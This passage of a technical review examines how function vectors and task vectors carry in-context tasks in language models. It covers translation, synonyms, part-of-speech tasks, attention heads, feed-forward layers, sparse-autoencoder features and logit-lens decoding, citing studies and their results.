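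Pythia 2.8B got 76% of the words right in the Spanish task with demonstrations, so ignorance of Spanish does not explain its weak result. French is less clear, because with demonstrations all three Pythia models were noticeably worse at translating into French (54–60%) than from it (74–82%). Recovery partly accounts for this because it compares the vector's performance with that of demonstrations.

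The way models split words into tokens might also matter, but it is probably not the main obstacle. A vocabulary built mainly from English text keeps common English words whole and breaks many Spanish and French words into fragments, which could make a foreign answer harder to produce. But Hendel and colleagues used only single-token answers for both vectors and demonstrations, so any remaining difficulty with tokens should have affected the demonstrations as well.

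Splitting can also make translation from Spanish into English harder, because the model may have to combine several fragments to get the meaning of the query. Pythia did this well, but the same difficulty might contribute to LLaMA's weaker recovery into English. This is a guess, because none of these studies compares words that a model splits with words that it keeps whole.

First-token scoring can also inflate translation scores. For example, *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025), which steers models by a different method, accepts any translation that begins with a correct answer. A model steered towards the German word for "red" may output "Rotwein" (red wine) and still count as correct. But this doesn't obviously explain why a vector should do so much worse than demonstrations.

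A better explanation may be that translation involves two instructions, to keep the meaning and to answer in a particular language. *Translation Heads* (2026) finds that largely separate sets of attention heads handle these two parts when a model translates whole sentences, according to a summary in *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors* (Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues, 2026). If a vector conveys "translate" clearly but "into Spanish" only weakly, it will work poorly on English-to-Spanish prompts. It could still work from Spanish to English, because a model trained mostly on English text tends to answer in English by default.

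This fits the results for Pythia and a finding for Gemma 3, a more recent family of Google models. Vectors built from the heads identified in *Translation Heads* made the 1- and 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 models translate about as well as a written instruction did, particularly into English.

The LLaMA results fit this explanation less well. LLaMA probably learned from more text in other languages, which may have given it a clearer representation of Spanish and French as targets. That would explain why it did well out of English, but not why recovery into English was lower. If the explanation is right, many of Pythia's wrong answers from English to Spanish should be English words or correct translations into some other language, but the published accuracies don't show which errors the models made.

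### One translation vector for many languages

Laiyk and colleagues tested directly whether a translation vector is tied to one target language. They used three small multilingual models, Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and Tiny Aya, and made separate function vectors from English-to-French, English-to-German and English-to-Spanish word pairs. They added each vector as

$$h'_\ell = h_\ell + \alpha\,\lVert h_\ell\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

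where $\alpha$ now sets the strength of the function vector $v$. Hidden states tend to get longer in later layers, so the formula scales the addition to keep it at a fixed proportion of the hidden state.

The test set had 120 English words with translations into ten languages, including Russian, Arabic, Chinese, Japanese and Hindi. For each translation, the group compared the rank of its first token in the model's list of predictions before and after adding the vector. A token that moved from 500th place to 100th, for example, improved by 400.

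All three vectors improved the average rank of correct translations in all ten languages, mostly when added in the middle layers. The gains were largest for Arabic, Hindi, Russian, Japanese and Chinese, whose words ranked much lower to begin with and so had more room to improve.

Single examples show the same spread. For "password", a vector raised the probability of the Italian "parola" by 11 percentage points in Gemma, the French "parole" by 5, the Spanish "contraseña" by 3 and the Russian "пароль" by just under 1. In Llama the effect was much more concentrated, with "contraseña" gaining 21 points and the Chinese, Japanese and Czech words each gaining half a point or less.

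The researchers conclude that the vectors carry a largely language-independent signal to translate. The evidence supports a shared signal but does not show that one vector can replace another. The researchers point out that a word's rank can improve greatly, for example from 10,000th to 5,000th, while the word remains far from being the answer. They do not report how often the French vector makes a model answer in German, or whether it favours French.

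There is good evidence that some vectors specify the target language. The English-to-French vector often made GPT-J give the listed French word, and sometimes made it continue in French. A vector could easily contain both a general signal to translate and a preference for one language, and their relative strength could depend on the model.

To find out why the effect spreads, Laiyk and colleagues also ranked the attention heads separately for several target languages and compared the top ten. All the languages shared eight of these heads in Gemma, seven in Llama and six in Tiny Aya. This overlap is weaker evidence than it seems, because the antonym and capital vectors of Todd and colleagues use exactly the same heads but trigger different tasks.

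A removal test gives stronger support. The group took away the part of each hidden state that points in the direction of the translation vector:

$$\tilde{h}_\ell = h_\ell - \alpha\,(h_\ell \cdot u)\,u, \qquad u = \frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

Removing this direction lowered the rank of correct translations, both in the language that the vector came from and in others. But scores on 11 general benchmarks, such as science questions and reading comprehension, changed by no more than three points. The models therefore seem to use this direction when they translate. All three models have only 2 to 3 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for larger ones.

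### Synonyms

Synonyms are the clearest exception to the claim that transplanting function vectors works on simple word mappings. When Todd and colleagues added function vectors to GPT-J at different layers, the synonym vector had little effect at any of them. Possible explanations include GPT-J being poor at the task even with demonstrations, the scoring rejecting good synonyms, and the method failing to extract a usable vector.

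Poor performance with demonstrations cannot be the direct cause, because the filter had removed the words that GPT-J got wrong. It could still be an indirect cause if it reflects a vague representation of the task, which would produce a poor vector.

Single-answer scoring is a more serious problem, because the filter does not remove it. Suppose GPT-J answers "large" with demonstrations and "huge" with the vector. If the listed answer is "large", the input word passes the filter, but the scoring counts "huge" as wrong even though it is also a good synonym.

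Newer models help to separate the explanations. The table gives the synonym results from *Steerable but Not Decodable*, with recovery calculated from them.

| Model | Zero-shot | With vector | Five demonstrations | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 20% | 35.7% | 58% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruct | 22% | 62.5% | 51% | 140% |
| Gemma 2 9B, base | 17% | 44.0% | 48% | 87% |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruct | 29% | 67.5% | 57% | 138% |
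| Mistral, base | 1% | 13.8% | 16% | 85% |
| Mistral, instruct | 9% | 36.7% | 18% | 308% |

The synonym vector helped in all six models, and in the three instruct models it outperformed five demonstrations. The 308% for Mistral means little because demonstrations added only nine points in that model. The results still show that at least some language models have a usable synonym vector.

When given demonstrations, models produced listed synonyms far less often than listed antonyms. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 58% on synonyms and 76% on antonyms, and the instruct version scored 51% and 86%. The gap could be explained by scoring that rejected many good synonyms, although the synonym task may also be harder.

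The GPT-J vector had almost no effect, probably because it was too weak or incomplete rather than because of single-answer scoring. The newer study's scoring was also strict, requiring the first token of an expected answer, yet its gains were still easy to see. Todd and colleagues note that some tasks benefit from more than the ten heads they used, whereas the newer method uses the whole hidden state and adjusts the strength. But the models and prompts also differ, so the method may not explain all of the improvement.

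Running the newer method on GPT-J would be a simple way to find out. It would also help to score answers against a full list of acceptable synonyms, as *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* does for its own tasks.

### Finding a noun in a sentence

In Han and colleagues' part-of-speech tagging task, the model must copy a word of a given part of speech from a sentence, not label the words. For example, if the target is a noun, the model should copy "dog" from "The old dog barked loudly".

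The group worked mainly with Llama 3.1 8B. Their sentences come from Wall Street Journal articles, and each contains a noun, an adjective, a verb, an adverb, a preposition and a pronoun, so any sentence could serve for any of the six tasks. Only the demonstrations indicated which type of word to copy. The group added a seventh set of prompts, called the null class, in which the answer to each sentence was a random word.

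They wanted to know how clearly the model's hidden states distinguish the tasks, so they defined a score called task decodability. For each task, they collected 100 hidden states from the position just before the answer. They then guessed the task behind each hidden state by a majority vote among its ten nearest neighbours. The score is the share of correct guesses:

$$\mathrm{TD} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{(h,z)\in\mathcal{S}} \mathbf{1}[\hat{z}(h) = z]$$

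Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of hidden states $h$ with their true tasks $z$, and $\hat{z}(h)$ is the guessed task. $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the guess is right and 0 otherwise. A score of 1 means hidden states from the same task always lie close together.

Nouns and pronouns formed clear clusters once the model had enough demonstrations. Adjectives and prepositions stayed mixed with the null class, as if the examples followed no rule. Tasks with higher decodability generally had higher accuracy in this model and four others. In OLMo 7B, whose developers published copies from different stages of training, decodability and accuracy rose together during training.

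The group also replaced hidden states at layer 15 with the average for the correct task. This improved accuracy by up to about 14% on tasks with clear clusters, such as nouns and verbs, but by only about 2% on adjectives and prepositions. Inserting the average for the null class reduced accuracy by up to about 15% on the clearly clustered tasks and about 6% on the others.

These gains are much smaller than those for capitals or antonyms, but the test was different. The paper's evaluations use four demonstrations by default, so the vector was probably improving a prompt that already showed the task rather than replacing the demonstrations.

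Recognising the task is also not enough for the model to perform it well. Across the part-of-speech tasks, average decodability was 0.68 and accuracy was 25.5%. When the researchers added an instruction to the prompt, such as to find the first noun, decodability rose to 0.97 but accuracy rose only to 34.4%. They warn that this decodability may be misleadingly high, because prompts with different instructions are easy to tell apart by their wording. Even so, the model still failed about two times in three when the prompt stated the task, so it must have some other difficulty.

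Fine-tuning gave much larger gains. Training the first ten layers produced a decodability of 0.95 and an accuracy of 69.4%. Training the last ten layers left decodability unchanged and raised accuracy to 33.9%. The researchers take this as evidence that early layers identify the task. Another possible explanation is that training the early layers made the model better at recognising nouns and verbs.

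Todd and colleagues' list tasks, such as picking the one verb among adjectives, are closer to an ordinary transplant. On these tasks, GPT-J picked the right word much more often with a function vector than with a zero-shot prompt alone.

### Labelling a single word

Sun and Toneva studied actual word labels in GPT-2. To find the attention heads involved, they ran the model on prompts with correct labels, such as "tree:noun, run:verb", and on prompts with the labels shuffled. They copied the output of one head at a time from the correct prompt into the shuffled one and measured how far this shifted the prediction towards the right label. Ten heads had notably large effects, three of them in the first layer.

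Todd and colleagues inserted an average over many prompts, but Sun and Toneva copied the output from a prompt with the same query. A head could therefore score well without representing the task, because its output already pointed to the label for that word.

They then computed a function vector from the ten heads to study whether GPT-2 uses similar computations to label words and to predict ordinary text. The similarity was greatest when the next token was a closing bracket or the punctuation at the end of a sentence. Neither they nor the other studies discussed here report a test in which the vector makes GPT-2 label words in a zero-shot prompt, so whether a transplant works for word labelling is an open question.

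Results are mixed on other tasks where, as with parts of speech, many inputs share the same answer. In LLaMA 13B, the task vectors of Hendel and colleagues raised accuracy from 1% to 70% on naming the continent of a place and from 2% to 76% on naming a person's native language. Recovery was about 86% on both, so having many inputs for each answer does not by itself prevent a task vector from working. However, Todd and colleagues found little effect in GPT-J on naming an athlete's sport or labeling a film review as positive or negative.

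A test of part-of-speech labelling would need equal numbers of nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, so that a vector couldn't score well just by favouring one label. A vector that raised the probability of all the labels equally might still do well, because information the model already has about each word could then determine which label it outputs. Researchers could check for this by comparing the function vector with one that only makes the label words more likely.

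## Which parts of the model carry the task and which supply the answer

To find out how a model forms a task vector and what later layers do with it, researchers record what an attention head or feed-forward layer adds to the hidden state, then replace or remove that contribution and measure how the prediction changes. For the prompt "hot → cold, up → down, big →", their results suggest that attention heads, mostly in the middle layers, bring information about the task to the final arrow, and that later layers use it to produce "small". The evidence is much more direct for the first step than for the second.

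### Attention to the demonstrations

The ten heads behind GPT-J's function vectors attend mostly to the outputs of the demonstrations, such as "cold" in a demonstration that pairs "hot" with "cold". Todd and colleagues found this pattern on several tasks, including capitals and plurals. It makes sense because earlier layers can already have brought information about "hot" to the position of "cold", so a head that copies from that position may pick up the relation between the two words as well as the word "cold" itself.

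Induction heads, which help models continue repeated text, behave similarly. If the text contains "A B" and later "A" again, an induction head attends to "B" and makes it a more likely continuation. Todd and colleagues tested GPT-J's heads on repeated sequences of random tokens. Only three of the ten behaved like induction heads: head 1 in layer 8, head 10 in layer 12 and head 6 in layer 24, which placed 49%, 56% and 31% of their attention, respectively, on the token that had followed the current token's earlier occurrence. Several of the others attended to outputs in demonstrations but did not show this pattern on random text. Copying alone could not produce "small", since the word is not in the prompt.

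Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared function-vector heads with induction heads in twelve models. They took the top 2% of heads on each measure and found little overlap, with the function-vector heads slightly deeper in the model. But heads of one type also tended to score fairly high on the other measure, so removing one type could partly remove the other. They therefore spared any top induction heads when removing function-vector heads, and vice versa. To remove a head, they replaced its output with its average, so the output no longer varied with the prompt. Removing function-vector heads reduced few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did, especially in larger models.

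*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports the same result for few-shot tasks in three newer models, including one that gained layers during training and one that runs some of its layers twice. But in those two models, induction heads mattered more for predicting tokens late in a long text.

Unlike transplants, these removals show that ordinary in-context learning depends on the function-vector heads. But the overall scores do not show how much a particular mapping, such as antonyms, depends on those heads.

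The size of a head's output is a poor guide to its role. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* selected heads by size alone, without subtracting their usual output, and the resulting capitals vector produced no correct answers at any strength.

The heads that represent a relation most consistently can differ from the heads that most affect the answer. *Causality ≠ Invariance* ranked heads by how similarly they represented the same relation in prompts with different formats. The top 20 shared almost no heads with the top 20 by effect on the answer, although both groups were in similar layers.

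Sun and Toneva found ten heads for part-of-speech labelling in GPT-2, three in the first layer and seven in the middle third of the model. The three in the first layer cannot have picked up a relation between a word and its label from the hidden state at the label, because first-layer heads have access only to individual tokens.

### How the demonstrations add up

A prompt usually contains several demonstrations, and the heads have to combine them. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, studied this mainly in Gemma-2-2B, using simple mappings such as country to capital and present to past tense. They computed a separate function vector for each prompt instead of averaging over many. They then blocked the last token's access to all but one demonstration, which gave a vector for that demonstration alone, and tested whether these vectors add up to the full one:

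$$v \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i v_i$$

Here $v$ is the function vector of a prompt with $n$ demonstrations, $v_i$ is the vector for demonstration $i$ alone, and $w_i$ is its weight. The group fitted one set of weights to a batch of prompts, so a weight could depend on a demonstration's position but not on its words.

The sum closely approximated the real vector. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, averaged at least 0.925. Adding the sum to zero-shot prompts also recovered most of the real vector's effect. Each demonstration therefore seems to contribute its own version of the task, and the heads roughly add these versions together. The group suggests that the contributions are largely redundant, which could explain why extra demonstrations soon stop helping.

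The heads normally attend more to later demonstrations, but they also attend more to unambiguous ones. For example, "put → put" fits both the past tense and simple copying, whereas "go → went" fits only the past tense. The researchers built past-tense prompts in which only three of the ten demonstrations were unambiguous. In the normal model, those three received 61% of the heads' attention to demonstrations. When the researchers prevented the demonstrations from attending to each other, this fell to 32%, roughly their share of the prompt. A demonstration's influence thus depends partly on what the earlier demonstrations contain.

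Attention between demonstrations could improve the function vector by changing where the heads attend or what they copy from there. In separate tests of the two, most of the benefit came from changes in where the heads attend. Changes in what they copy helped in some cases and hurt in others.

They also tested whether the query affects which demonstrations the last token attends to. They computed the last token's attention as if the prompt had contained a different query or different demonstrations. On most ambiguous tasks, changing the query mainly reduced the total attention to demonstrations, while changing the demonstrations shifted attention from clear ones to ambiguous ones. Capitalisation was an exception because the query itself helped to determine which task the prompt showed. The other results fit Hendel and colleagues' assumption that the task vector depends on the demonstrations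 and not on the query.

### Loss of effect in later layers

Adding a function vector works best in the early and middle layers. In Todd and colleagues' tests, the effect dropped sharply around layers 20–25 of 40 in Llama 2 13B and after layer 48 of 80 in Llama 2 70B. It was generally close to zero by about two thirds of the way through the model.

Function vectors work less well when added near the model's final layers. A vector added at any layer remains part of the sum that produces the prediction, so if a function vector worked simply by making certain words more likely, it should work about as well when added late. The drop is evidence that later layers process the vector further to produce the answer.

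Another possible explanation is that hidden states grow longer in later layers, which would make a vector of fixed length less influential there. *Steerable but Not Decodable* provides some evidence against this explanation, because it also varied the strength of the vector and the best layers were still early. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, the best layer was on average about 11 for antonyms and between 6 and 7 for capitals. In the instruct version, it was about 5 for capitals. When the researchers applied the model's final output step to intermediate hidden states, the correct capital was rarely among the top ten tokens before layer 30. The answer therefore became readable more than 20 layers after the best layer for adding the vector.

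One of GPT-J's ten heads fits this account poorly because it is in layer 24 of 28, where adding a whole function vector has almost no effect. Todd and colleagues found it using prompts with shuffled labels, so it may help by making typical answers more likely rather than by triggering the task.

### From "Poland" to "Warsaw"

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, examined how a model produces the answer. They showed GPT2-Medium, which has 24 layers, one example and then asked it for the capital of Poland. They applied the model's output step to the hidden state at the last position after every layer. The top prediction was "Poland" from layer 15 to layer 18 (counting from 0) and "Warsaw" from layer 19 on.

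The researchers traced the change to the feed-forward layer in layer 19:

$$h_{19} = \tilde{h}_{19} + o_{19}$$

Here $\tilde{h}_{19}$ is the hidden state just before the feed-forward layer, when it still represents Poland, and $o_{19}$ is that layer's output. If $o_{19}$ represents a general step from country to capital, it should also work for other countries.

One test of this used prompts such as "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free". The model would normally continue with "China", and nothing in the prompt suggests a capital. Replacing the outputs of the feed-forward layers from layer 18 to the end with the vector from the Poland prompt made "Beijing" the top prediction. Across all countries, the correct capital ranked first 21.3% of the time, and its average rank rose from about 10th to 3rd. The same method succeeded 53.5% of the time for capitalising words and 7.8%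 for past tenses.

A fixed addition can therefore account for much of the mapping, but not reliably. The replacement had no real effect in about 37% of the country tests. Changing a single layer raised the probability of the answer but did not make it the most likely output. In GPT-J, the method worked well for capitalisation but only weakly for capitals and past tenses, so the result may not describe how larger models usually find a capital.

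The pattern also depended on the type of relation. It appeared for two one-to-one relations, adding "un-" to an adjective and putting a verb into the third person, but mostly not for plurals. It did not appear for a person's nationality, a country's language or an animal's category, where many inputs can share an answer. Poor performance does not explain the difference, because GPT2-Medium scored 73% on nationality but only 12% on the "un-" adjectives. However, Merullo and colleagues compared these relations only by reading predictions at each layer. Where the pattern was missing, the input word did not become the top prediction along the way, but a feed-forward layer might still have supplied the answer.

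Function vectors do not have this restriction. LLaMA 13B did well at naming people's native languages with a task vector, even though many people share a language. Function vectors also work on cycles such as the days of the week, which a fixed offset cannot produce for the same reason it cannot produce antonyms. With a "next item" function vector from Todd and colleagues, GPT-J answered "Monday" for "Sunday", "January" for "December" and "a" for "z". Without the vector, it repeated the input each time.

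The two kinds of vector work at different depths because they have different roles. A function vector specifies the task, so it must be present before the layers that carry out the task. The vector that Merullo and colleagues extracted is the output of such a layer. It can turn "China" into "Beijing" only once the hidden state at the last position represents China. In the Poland example, the country's name became the top prediction at that position only at layer 15, so in earlier layers the vector would have had little to act on.

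This difference also helps explain why the late vector suits one-to-one relations. Adding the same vector to two different names always gives two different results, so it cannot turn both into exactly the same representation of "French". A function vector avoids this problem because later layers can respond differently to each query. On capitals, the two mechanisms may work in sequence, with the function vector setting the task and a feed-forward layer then converting the country's representation into the capital's, but neither group tested them together.

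### Features that detect and trigger a task

Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, used a sparse autoencoder to break task vectors into smaller parts. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to express a hidden state as a combination of a few vectors from a large fixed set. These vectors are called features, and many correspond to something recognisable, such as the name of a country. The researchers used word mappings from Todd and colleagues and worked mainly with Gemma 1 2B, which has 18 layers.

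When the researchers ran a task vector through the autoencoder, they got more than ten features, most of them unrelated to the task. A task vector is an average over many prompts, so it may be too different from the individual hidden states that the autoencoder learned from. They therefore adjusted the feature weights $\theta$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NLL}}(\theta) + \lambda\lVert\theta\rVert_1$$

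The first term is larger when the rebuilt vector makes the correct answers to zero-shot prompts less likely. The second term pushes most of the weights to zero, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly. This cut the number of active features by about 70% without weakening the vector's effect.

The remaining features included what the group calls task-execution features. In ordinary text, these become active just before a word that completes the task. For example, an antonym feature is active on "and" in "hot and cold". In prompts with demonstrations, about 90% of their activity was on the arrows. Adding one of these features to a zero-shot prompt usually helped with only one task, but translation tasks shared a general feature and needed another to specify the language. This fits the idea that a translation vector has to contain two separate instructions.

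A second group, called task-detection features, becomes active when a task has just been completed. About 97% of their activity was on output tokens, such as "cold" in "hot → cold". Removing these features while keeping the attention weights fixed made the matching execution features much less active. The link was unusually weak for naming a person's profession and for turning verbs into their "-ing" form.

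These results fit well with the attention patterns in GPT-J. Information about the task appears at the outputs of the demonstrations, and attention heads can carry it from there to the final arrow. The name "task-execution" can mislead, because an antonym feature on the arrow does not contain the answer "small", which later layers still have to produce. The account is also incomplete, because a circuit of about 500 features, each tied to a type of token, preserved only about 60% of the model's performance, and the search covered only layers 10 to 17.

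Adding task vectors to this model worked best at layer 12 of 18, about two thirds of the way up. In the models Todd and colleagues tested, function vectors had already lost most of their effect by that depth. The depth at which a vector stops working may therefore vary between models.

### Heads that suppress the correct answer

Some of the heads that respond to demonstrations make the correct answer less likely. Han-yu Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, calls these heads "cancellers" and uses "writers" for the heads that support the correct answer. The main experiments used abstract rules rather than word mappings. Three small Pythia models were given four pairs of numbers, each labelled A or B, and had to label a fifth pair. Under one rule, the label was A if the numbers added up to more than 7.

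Wang first selected heads whose contribution to the answer depended on the labels, then assigned their roles by changing the rule behind the demonstrations and measuring how each head affected the result. On new prompts, setting the cancellers' outputs to zero raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six combinations of model and rule type. In one combination, removing the writers and removing the cancellers had large opposite effects, but removing both had almost none, so heads with large opposing contributions can have little combined effect.

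However, the models could barely do these tasks, scoring only 55–61% with two possible labels. Such heads may not interfere when a model can do the task well. Wang also selected the heads by a different method from Todd and colleagues, so these heads may not be the ones that make up a function vector.

Wang then removed the same groups of heads in Pythia 410M on two word mappings. Removing the writers made the correct answer less likely for both antonyms and capitals. Removing either of the two groups of cancellers made the correct capital more likely. For antonyms, though, removing one canceller group made the correct answer much less likely, and removing the other had no clear effect. A head's role therefore depends on the task, and this experiment provides no good evidence that the cancellers suppress correct antonyms.

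### Removing heads after inserting a vector

Researchers can test directly whether a function vector needs later components by inserting the vector and then removing those components. Wessel did this in Gemma 2-2B, again with abstract rules (*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, 2026). In the ABA rule, the third word repeats the first, as in "cup, tree, cup". In the ABB rule, it repeats the second. The words are arbitrary, so their meanings do not help predict the third word.

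Earlier, *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) described three sets of attention heads for such tasks. The first represents each word by its role in the pattern, the second predicts the role that comes next, and the third retrieves the matching word. The heads in the second set, called symbolic induction heads, resemble function-vector heads in their location and in what they attend to. The paper suggests viewing their output as a function vector.

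Wessel built one vector for each rule, multiplied it by 25, and added it at layer 12 to prompts with no demonstrations. Wessel then set the outputs of either seven symbolic induction heads or nine retrieval heads to zero at the last position.

| Condition | ABA rule | ABB rule |
|---|---|---|
| No vector | 1% | 11% |
| Function vector | 86% | 89% |
| Function vector, symbolic induction heads removed | 65% | 89% |
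| Function vector, retrieval heads removed | 13% | 29% |

The vector fully replaced the induction heads for the ABB rule and partly replaced them for the ABA rule, but it mostly failed without the retrieval heads. It evidently supplied the rule, and the retrieval heads were needed to turn that rule into an answer. Random vectors of the same length gave only 0.5% accuracy, so the vector's length does not explain its success.

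This is the clearest demonstration that a function vector depends on later components, but the answer, "cup", was already in the prompt, so the retrieval heads only had to copy it. After an antonym vector, the model has to retrieve "big" from the query and then find "small", which is not in the prompt. Wessel did not test antonyms or any other word mapping, so the fall from 86% to 13% does not show which components supply "small".

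### Where the answers are stored

Merullo and colleagues provide some evidence that feed-forward layers supply answers that are not in the prompt. They used a task about coloured objects in which the prompt mentions a "brown" sheet of paper. The model had to answer "Brown" when the example answer was "Silver", but could copy "brown" from the prompt when the example answer was "silver". They then removed feed-forward layers, starting from the top. In BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters, removing 24 of them reduced accuracy by 73% when the model had to capitalise the word, but by only 17% when it could copy it.

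The difference in this test is a capital letter, not a fact or a word's meaning. The group found a similar contrast for capital cities, which is more relevant to stored knowledge. Again, removing whole layers shows that the model needs them, but not that they store the link between Poland and Warsaw. They might instead help process a fact the model has retrieved elsewhere. Laiyk and colleagues describe earlier work on word translation that also found a small set of attention heads and feed-forward layers with distinct roles. Fine-tuning those components improved translation, but that does not show where the model stores the word pairs either.

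Most of the other studies could not have found where answers are stored, because they traced only attention heads. These include Todd and colleagues' search, Wang's experiments on cancellers and Wessel's removals. Kharlapenko and colleagues included feed-forward layers but excluded the first ten layers, where the model might already retrieve information about a word.

Merullo and colleagues mention another mechanism, which Geva and colleagues proposed in 2023. Layers add facts about Poland to the hidden state at the word "Poland", and attention heads then copy the relevant one to the end of the prompt. In that case, "Warsaw" would be available before the task vector had any effect, and the vector would only help to select it. The alternative is that the model copies "Poland" to the last position and looks up the capital there. None of these tracing studies tested which happens after a transplant.

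## What information the vector contains

Tracing which components build and use a function vector does not show what the vector itself represents. None of its numbers has an obvious meaning, so the simplest way to interpret it is to convert it into words with the model's output step. Researchers call this method the logit lens:

$$D(v) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(v)\big)$$

Here $v$ is the vector, LN is a normalising step that discards the vector's length, and $W_U$ is a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. A token scores highly if its row points in roughly the same direction as the normalised vector, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

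### Vectors decoded into words

Todd and colleagues decoded their GPT-J function vectors in this way. The table lists the five most probable tokens for some of the tasks.

| Task | Most probable tokens |
|---|---|
| Country to capital | Moscow, Bangkok, Paris, London, Madrid |
| Antonym | lesser, counterpart, wrong, negate, destroy |
| Synonym | edible, adjective, noun, slang, caster |
| English to French | masc, embr, è and two stray symbols |
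| Present to past tense | received, changed, killed, answered, Changed |

For most tasks, the vector decodes to tokens that are possible answers, such as capital cities or past-tense verbs. The antonym vector instead decodes to words that suggest opposition, such as "counterpart" and "negate". The synonym vector decodes partly to dictionary terms. GPT-J may have treated the synonym pairs as something like dictionary entries, which would fit the vector's weak effect. However, three tokens are little evidence for that.

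The English–French vector decodes to meaningless fragments, as do the German and Spanish ones. The French vector still often produced the right translation, so a vector can work even when its decoding is unreadable.

Hendel and colleagues decoded their task vectors in several models and got very different results. In LLaMA 13B, the top tokens for capitals included "Paris", "capital", "cities" and "administrative", and those for French-to-English translation included "English" and "translate". These descriptions of the task appeared nowhere in the prompts. The lists also contained many unrelated tokens, such as "Mason" and "Santi", so it is easy to overrate the lists by picking out only the words that make sense.

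GPT-J's task vectors decoded mostly to typical outputs, such as "London" for capitals and "getting" for the "-ing" form of verbs. In Pythia 12B, the capitals vector decoded to little more than "the", "in" and single capital letters.

A readable decoding is a poor guide to how well a vector works. Pythia's French-to-English vector decoded to letters and common short words but gave the right translation 68% of the time, while LLaMA 13B's readable vector did so 54% of the time. The two models also differ in other ways.

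*Steerable but Not Decodable* uses a stricter measure, the share of a vector's top 50 tokens that match any correct output of the task. The average ranged from 0.3% to 3.5% across models. Even vectors that gave over 90% accuracy, for example on plurals, decoded mostly to fragments such as "deo" and "aday".

This is much worse than the word lists from GPT-J would suggest. The difference may arise because the study subtracted activity on zero-shot prompts. Those prompts named the task, so the subtraction could have removed some of the words related to it.

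### Rebuilding a vector from its words

If the capitals vector worked only by making capital cities more likely, any other vector with the same decoding should work just as well. Todd and colleagues tested this by building new vectors to match the decodings of the old ones:

$$\hat{v}_k = \arg\min_v\ \mathrm{CE}\big(Q_k,\, D(v)\big)$$

The target $Q_k$ is the original vector's decoding, restricted to its $k$ most probable tokens. CE is the cross-entropy, which is lowest when the new vector's decoding matches the target. The group built one set of vectors to match the top 100 tokens and another to match the whole vocabulary of about 50,000. Both sets matched their targets nearly perfectly. The group then added the new vectors to zero-shot prompts.

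| Task | Original vector | Top 100 tokens matched | All tokens matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 83.2% | 58.1% | 29.0% |
| Antonym | 48.2% | 4.8% | 39.6% |
| English to French | 44.7% | 4.8% | 42.0% |
| Capitalisation | 70.5% | 5.7% | 51.5% |
| Singular to plural | 47.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% |
| Present to past tense | 19.7% | 4.4% | 6.8% |

For antonyms and translation, a vector built to match the top 100 tokens in the function vector's decoding was almost useless, so these function vectors do not work just by promoting those tokens.

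Capitals are a partial exception. A hundred tokens may include enough city names to indicate that the answer should be a city, and the model can then output one that fits the country. Oddly, matching the whole vocabulary worked less well than matching 100 tokens, but both results varied widely between runs.

The group concludes that function vectors contain information beyond their output vocabulary. The results from matching all tokens are weaker evidence for this, because those vectors retained 82% of the original accuracy on antonyms and 94% on translation. An exact match to 50,000 probabilities would also largely fix the vector's direction, since the vector has only 4,096 numbers.

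The remaining loss of accuracy could therefore come from small errors in the match, or from the vector's length, which the normalising step discards and the rebuilt vector may not reproduce. Neither explanation would mean that the original vector held information that a full decoding cannot express. Rescaling the rebuilt vectors to the length of the originals would be an easy way to check whether length contributes to the loss.

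### Changes that depend on the query

Decoding a function vector on its own leaves out the query. Todd and colleagues also measured how much the vector changes the probability of each token $w$ in a particular prompt $p$:

$$\Delta(w) = \log f(p \mid h_\ell := h_\ell + v_t)[w] - \log f(p)[w]$$

With the query "South Africa", the capitals vector most increased the log probabilities of the first tokens of Pretoria (by 4.7), Johannesburg (4.2), Durban (4.0), Cape Town (3.9) and Kimberley (3.7). The five cities in the vector's own decoding gained much less, from 0.2 for Madrid to 1.3 for London. In natural logarithms, an increase of 4.7 makes a token about 110 times as likely, and one of 1.3 less than four times as likely.

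Similarly, with the query "static", the antonym vector mainly promoted "evolving", "flexible" and "dynamic", and barely changed "counterpart" and "destroy". With "advertisement", the English–French vector strongly promoted the beginnings of "annonce", a valid translation, although the listed answer was "publicité".

Later layers must combine the vector with the query, because a vector that only added a fixed amount to each word's score would favour the same words for every query. This is also consistent with the vector losing its effect near the end of the model.

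The South African example also suggests that the vector is not very precise. Johannesburg and Durban are not capitals, yet they gained almost as much as Pretoria. With "Syria", Raqqa and Aleppo rose along with Damascus. The vector seems to promote cities in the right country in general, and the capital may rank first partly because it was already more likely. But these are only a few examples, which the group chose as illustrations.

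### Clusters of task vectors

If a vector represents a task, it should not depend much on which examples produced it. Hendel and colleagues plotted their LLaMA 7B vectors in two dimensions using t-SNE, which tries to keep similar vectors close together. The vectors for each task formed a separate cluster, and clusters for similar tasks, such as translation between different languages, tended to be near each other.

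The clusters do not prove that the vectors represent the relation between inputs and outputs. Prompts for the capitals task mostly name countries and cities, so their vectors could cluster because of the subject matter alone. The part-of-speech clusters that Han and colleagues found are better evidence, because all the tasks in that study used similar sentences.

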